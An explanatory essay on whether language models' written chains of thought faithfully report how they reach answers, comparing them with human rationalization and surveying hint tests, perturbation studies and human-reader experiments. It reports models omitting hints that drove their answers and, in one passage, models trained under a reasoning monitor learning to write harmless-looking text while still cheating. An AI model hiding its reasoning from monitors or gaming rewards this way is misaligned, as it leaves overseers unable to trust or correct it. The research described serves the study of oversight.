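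For example, a taboo in Fiji forbids pregnant and nursing women to eat certain seafood. Most of it is toxic and especially risky for fetuses and infants, but most mothers avoid it because of the taboo. A mother who says she avoids the seafood because it is dangerous is wrong about her reason, but mostly right about the seafood. She may then decide not to feed it to her baby or anyone who is ill.

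It is less obvious why people should invent true reasons. Someone who instinctively jumps back from a snake could conclude that snakes bite or, in Cushman's example, that they shoot crossbows. Cushman suggests that people choose between such beliefs roughly as Bayes' rule recommends:

P(belief | action) is proportional to P(action | belief) × P(belief)

Both beliefs would make a person jump, so the first factor doesn't separate them. The second factor does, because anyone who knows a little about animals will think it very unlikely that a snake can use a crossbow.

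This depends on the behaviour being sensible in the first place. The Fijian taboo also covers some harmless seafood, so the mother will form a few false beliefs. A shopper who decides that the stockings on the right have a finer weave has learned nothing true. Cushman claims only that rationalization is useful on average, and the argument is theoretical, so it doesn't show how often invented reasons are right.

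Similarly, the reasoning a model writes in STaR after seeing the correct answer didn't produce that answer, but training on it can still improve the model.

### Testing a model with a hint

Another of Nisbett and Wilson's experiments closely resembles the main test of faithfulness in models. Students memorised pairs of words, such as "ocean" and "moon", and later answered questions, one of which asked them to name a detergent. The word pairs doubled the average chance of the expected answer ("Tide" for the detergent question) from 10% to 20%. The students almost never gave the word pairs as a reason. They said instead that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mother used it.

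For a language model, the test goes like this:

1. Researchers ask a question and record the model's answer.
2. They ask it again with a hint added, usually one that points to a wrong answer.
3. They pick out the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer.
4. They check whether the model's explanation mentions the hint.

If the model switches its answer on 40 questions and mentions the hint in 10 of those explanations, the acknowledgment rate is 25%. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) uses a mild hint, in which the user suggests an answer and adds "but I'm not sure".

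In 2023, Turpin and others ran an early test of whether explanations report how models reached their answers. They wrote multiple-choice prompts in which the correct answer to every example question was in the same position, such as B. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose that position even when it was wrong, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* that the models' explanations never mentioned the pattern and gave detailed arguments for the wrong answers.

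Those models are now very old. In 2025, Anthropic tested reasoning models with several kinds of hint. Barez and colleagues report that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (Jia and Mu, 2026) gives a lower figure for the same study, under 20%. In a separate study by Chua and Evans, DeepSeek-R1 mentioned hints 59% of the time and DeepSeek-V3, which is not a reasoning model, only 7%. Training a model to reason therefore seems to make it more likely to mention hints, though it still often leaves them out.

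Researchers have also compared explanations with the model's internal computations. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a hard trigonometry problem and a hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote out a calculation in which a cosine came to 0.8, but it had got the 0.8 by working backwards from the 4. The same model added 36 and 59 partly by using a stored pattern for adding numbers of about that size. When asked how, it described adding the digits and carrying the one. Like the shoppers, it gave a plausible account of how someone might reach the answer.

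Zaman and Srivastava have warned that the hint test can make models look less faithful than they are, because a model may leave out the hint but accurately report the rest of its work. A model that mentions the hint may also leave out other causes. Nisbett and Wilson ran into a similar problem with people. When they asked students directly about the word pairs, about a third said the pairs had probably influenced them, but for some answers, the number who said this was far higher than the number the pairs could have influenced.

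Developers may be able to train models to mention hints more often. In *CRoS* (2026), a model had to continue a number sequence whose next number was 1, with a hint that the answer was 0. After the training, it still switched to 0, but it wrote that the next number should be 0 to match the provided answer. The answer was still wrong, but the explanation was more faithful, so a reader could see what had gone wrong.

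### Is a chain of thought an explanation?

Barez and colleagues argue that a chain of thought is not enough to explain a model's answer. They say that a faithful explanation should meet four conditions:

- The stated steps affect the answer.
- The answer depends on the stated reasons and not on something else.
- The explanation leaves out no important cause.
- The reasoning is sound.

The last condition is debatable, because an accurate report of bad reasoning would fail it. The others are reasonable, and models' explanations also fail them in ways other than omitting hints. For example, a model finding the perimeter of a right triangle with short sides of 5 and 12 cm may write that the long side is 16 cm, when it is 13. It may then use 13 in the final sum without comment and get the correct answer, 30 cm. Following the written steps would give 33 cm.

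Barez and colleagues think this partly reflects how transformers work. A network may recall a fact, match a pattern and do a calculation at the same time, while a written explanation can only present one step at a time. Such an explanation will usually leave something out, even if nothing in it is false.

They also looked at how other researchers use chains of thought. Of 1,000 papers from 2024 and 2025, 21.7% relied on the text as an account of what the model had computed, including 14 of the 35 medical papers. These figures suggest that the mistake is common, but they are rough, because GPT-4o sorted the papers into five levels and its ratings were within one level of a human reader's only 80% of the time.

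Barez and colleagues defend holding models' explanations to a higher standard than people's, even though people rationalize too. They argue that we can often check people's accounts against documents and other evidence, and that we can inspect a model's internal workings in ways we can't or shouldn't inspect a person's mind. They also point out that training can teach a model to hide its aims. In a 2025 study by Baker and others, models trained under a monitor that read their reasoning learned to write harmless-looking text while they continued to cheat.

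The paper's title is stronger than its conclusion. Barez and colleagues accept that chains of thought are useful for monitoring models, and mainly ask people who use them as explanations to check them by other means.

### What readers make of the text

Even when the text does influence the answer, readers may misjudge how. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) tested 80 people with university degrees on reasoning by DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3. Each of the 50 questions asked which of four sentences in the reasoning, if removed, would make the model write something different in place of a given later sentence. Only one of the four would have this effect.

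Participants were right 29% of the time, when guessing would give 25%. The best participant scored 48%. On half of the questions, at least half of the participants agreed on an answer, but that answer was right only 40% of the time. People with more experience of AI or a background in science or technology did no better.

In one example of this difficulty, a runner does several sprints of 60 metres, and the marked sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." The correct choice was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step," because without it the model started to plan its solution instead of repeating the distance. The question is hard because another earlier sentence gives the same distance and looks like the obvious choice.

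The test may underestimate readers. Removing the sentence about 60 metres changed nothing, perhaps because the problem also gave the distance. A reader who chose that sentence could be right about where the fact came from and wrong only about the effect of removing it. The problems were also simple school mathematics, which the models could probably have solved with much less text. Still, people who read a chain of thought to find out which step led to which need to answer questions of this kind, and readers in the test did barely better than chance.

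Language models aren't much better at telling from the text which steps matter. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured each step's importance by restarting a model from that point 50 times and counting how often it reached the same final answer. Two steps in one solution looked almost identical, since in both the model wrote that it might have made a mistake. One had no effect on the chance of reaching the final answer, while the other raised it from about 52% to 94%. Language models that read the solutions picked out the important steps better than chance, but far less well than was possible. Extra training helped a good deal with solutions that ended in a wrong answer and much less with correct ones.

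Du and colleagues also used this method with a planted hint. A small reasoning model judged 100 stories about personal disputes. The share of its responses with at least one step that clearly changed the likely answer was 58% without the hint and 15% with it. The hint had usually settled the answer before the model wrote its first step, and the reasoning that followed made little difference.

### When the model needs the text

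Many of these tests use questions that the model can answer with little writing, or hints that give it an answer. When a problem is too hard to solve without written steps, the text must carry part of the computation. For example, if a model reliably finds the ball after a long list of cup swaps, some of its intermediate results must have passed through the text.

Jia and Mu tested whether models depend more on their text when problems are harder. They took questions that a model had answered correctly, altered one step of its reasoning, deleted everything after that step and made the model continue. These are the results for Gemma-2-9B, a small model:

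| Questions | Accuracy before any changes | Wrong answers after an altered step |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 86.5% | 3.9% |
| Knowledge of many subjects | 74.8% | 22.3% |
| Harder reasoning problems | 57.9% | 40.9% |

On the school problems, the model nearly always ignored the altered step and still reached the right answer. The sets were altered in different ways, which could have distorted the comparison, so Jia and Mu also made the same kind of change to easy and hard problems. Changing a number led to a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases on the school problems and 64.5% on many-step arithmetic. A small model trained to reason was less likely to follow the altered steps, and its gap between easy and hard problems was narrower.

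Other evidence supports this. Du and colleagues found that solutions to difficult competition problems almost always contained a step that mattered, while solutions to easier problems often didn't. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) describes research in which the written steps influenced the answer more on problems that needed more computation and in models trained specifically to reason.

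This is a good reason to read a model's reasoning on hard tasks. A model that needs many steps to plan something harmful may have to write some of them down, where a monitor can find them. But even when a model needs the text to reach its answer, the text can leave out part of how it got there. Jia and Mu stress that their test shows whether the text constrains the answer, not whether it reports what the network did. A model could write down every intermediate result it needs but omit the hint that made it choose one method over another.

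The argument also applies only to problems that the model can't solve without writing. In December 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute reported that leading models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. This year's model may not need to write out its steps for a problem where last year's model did, so researchers have to test each new model again.
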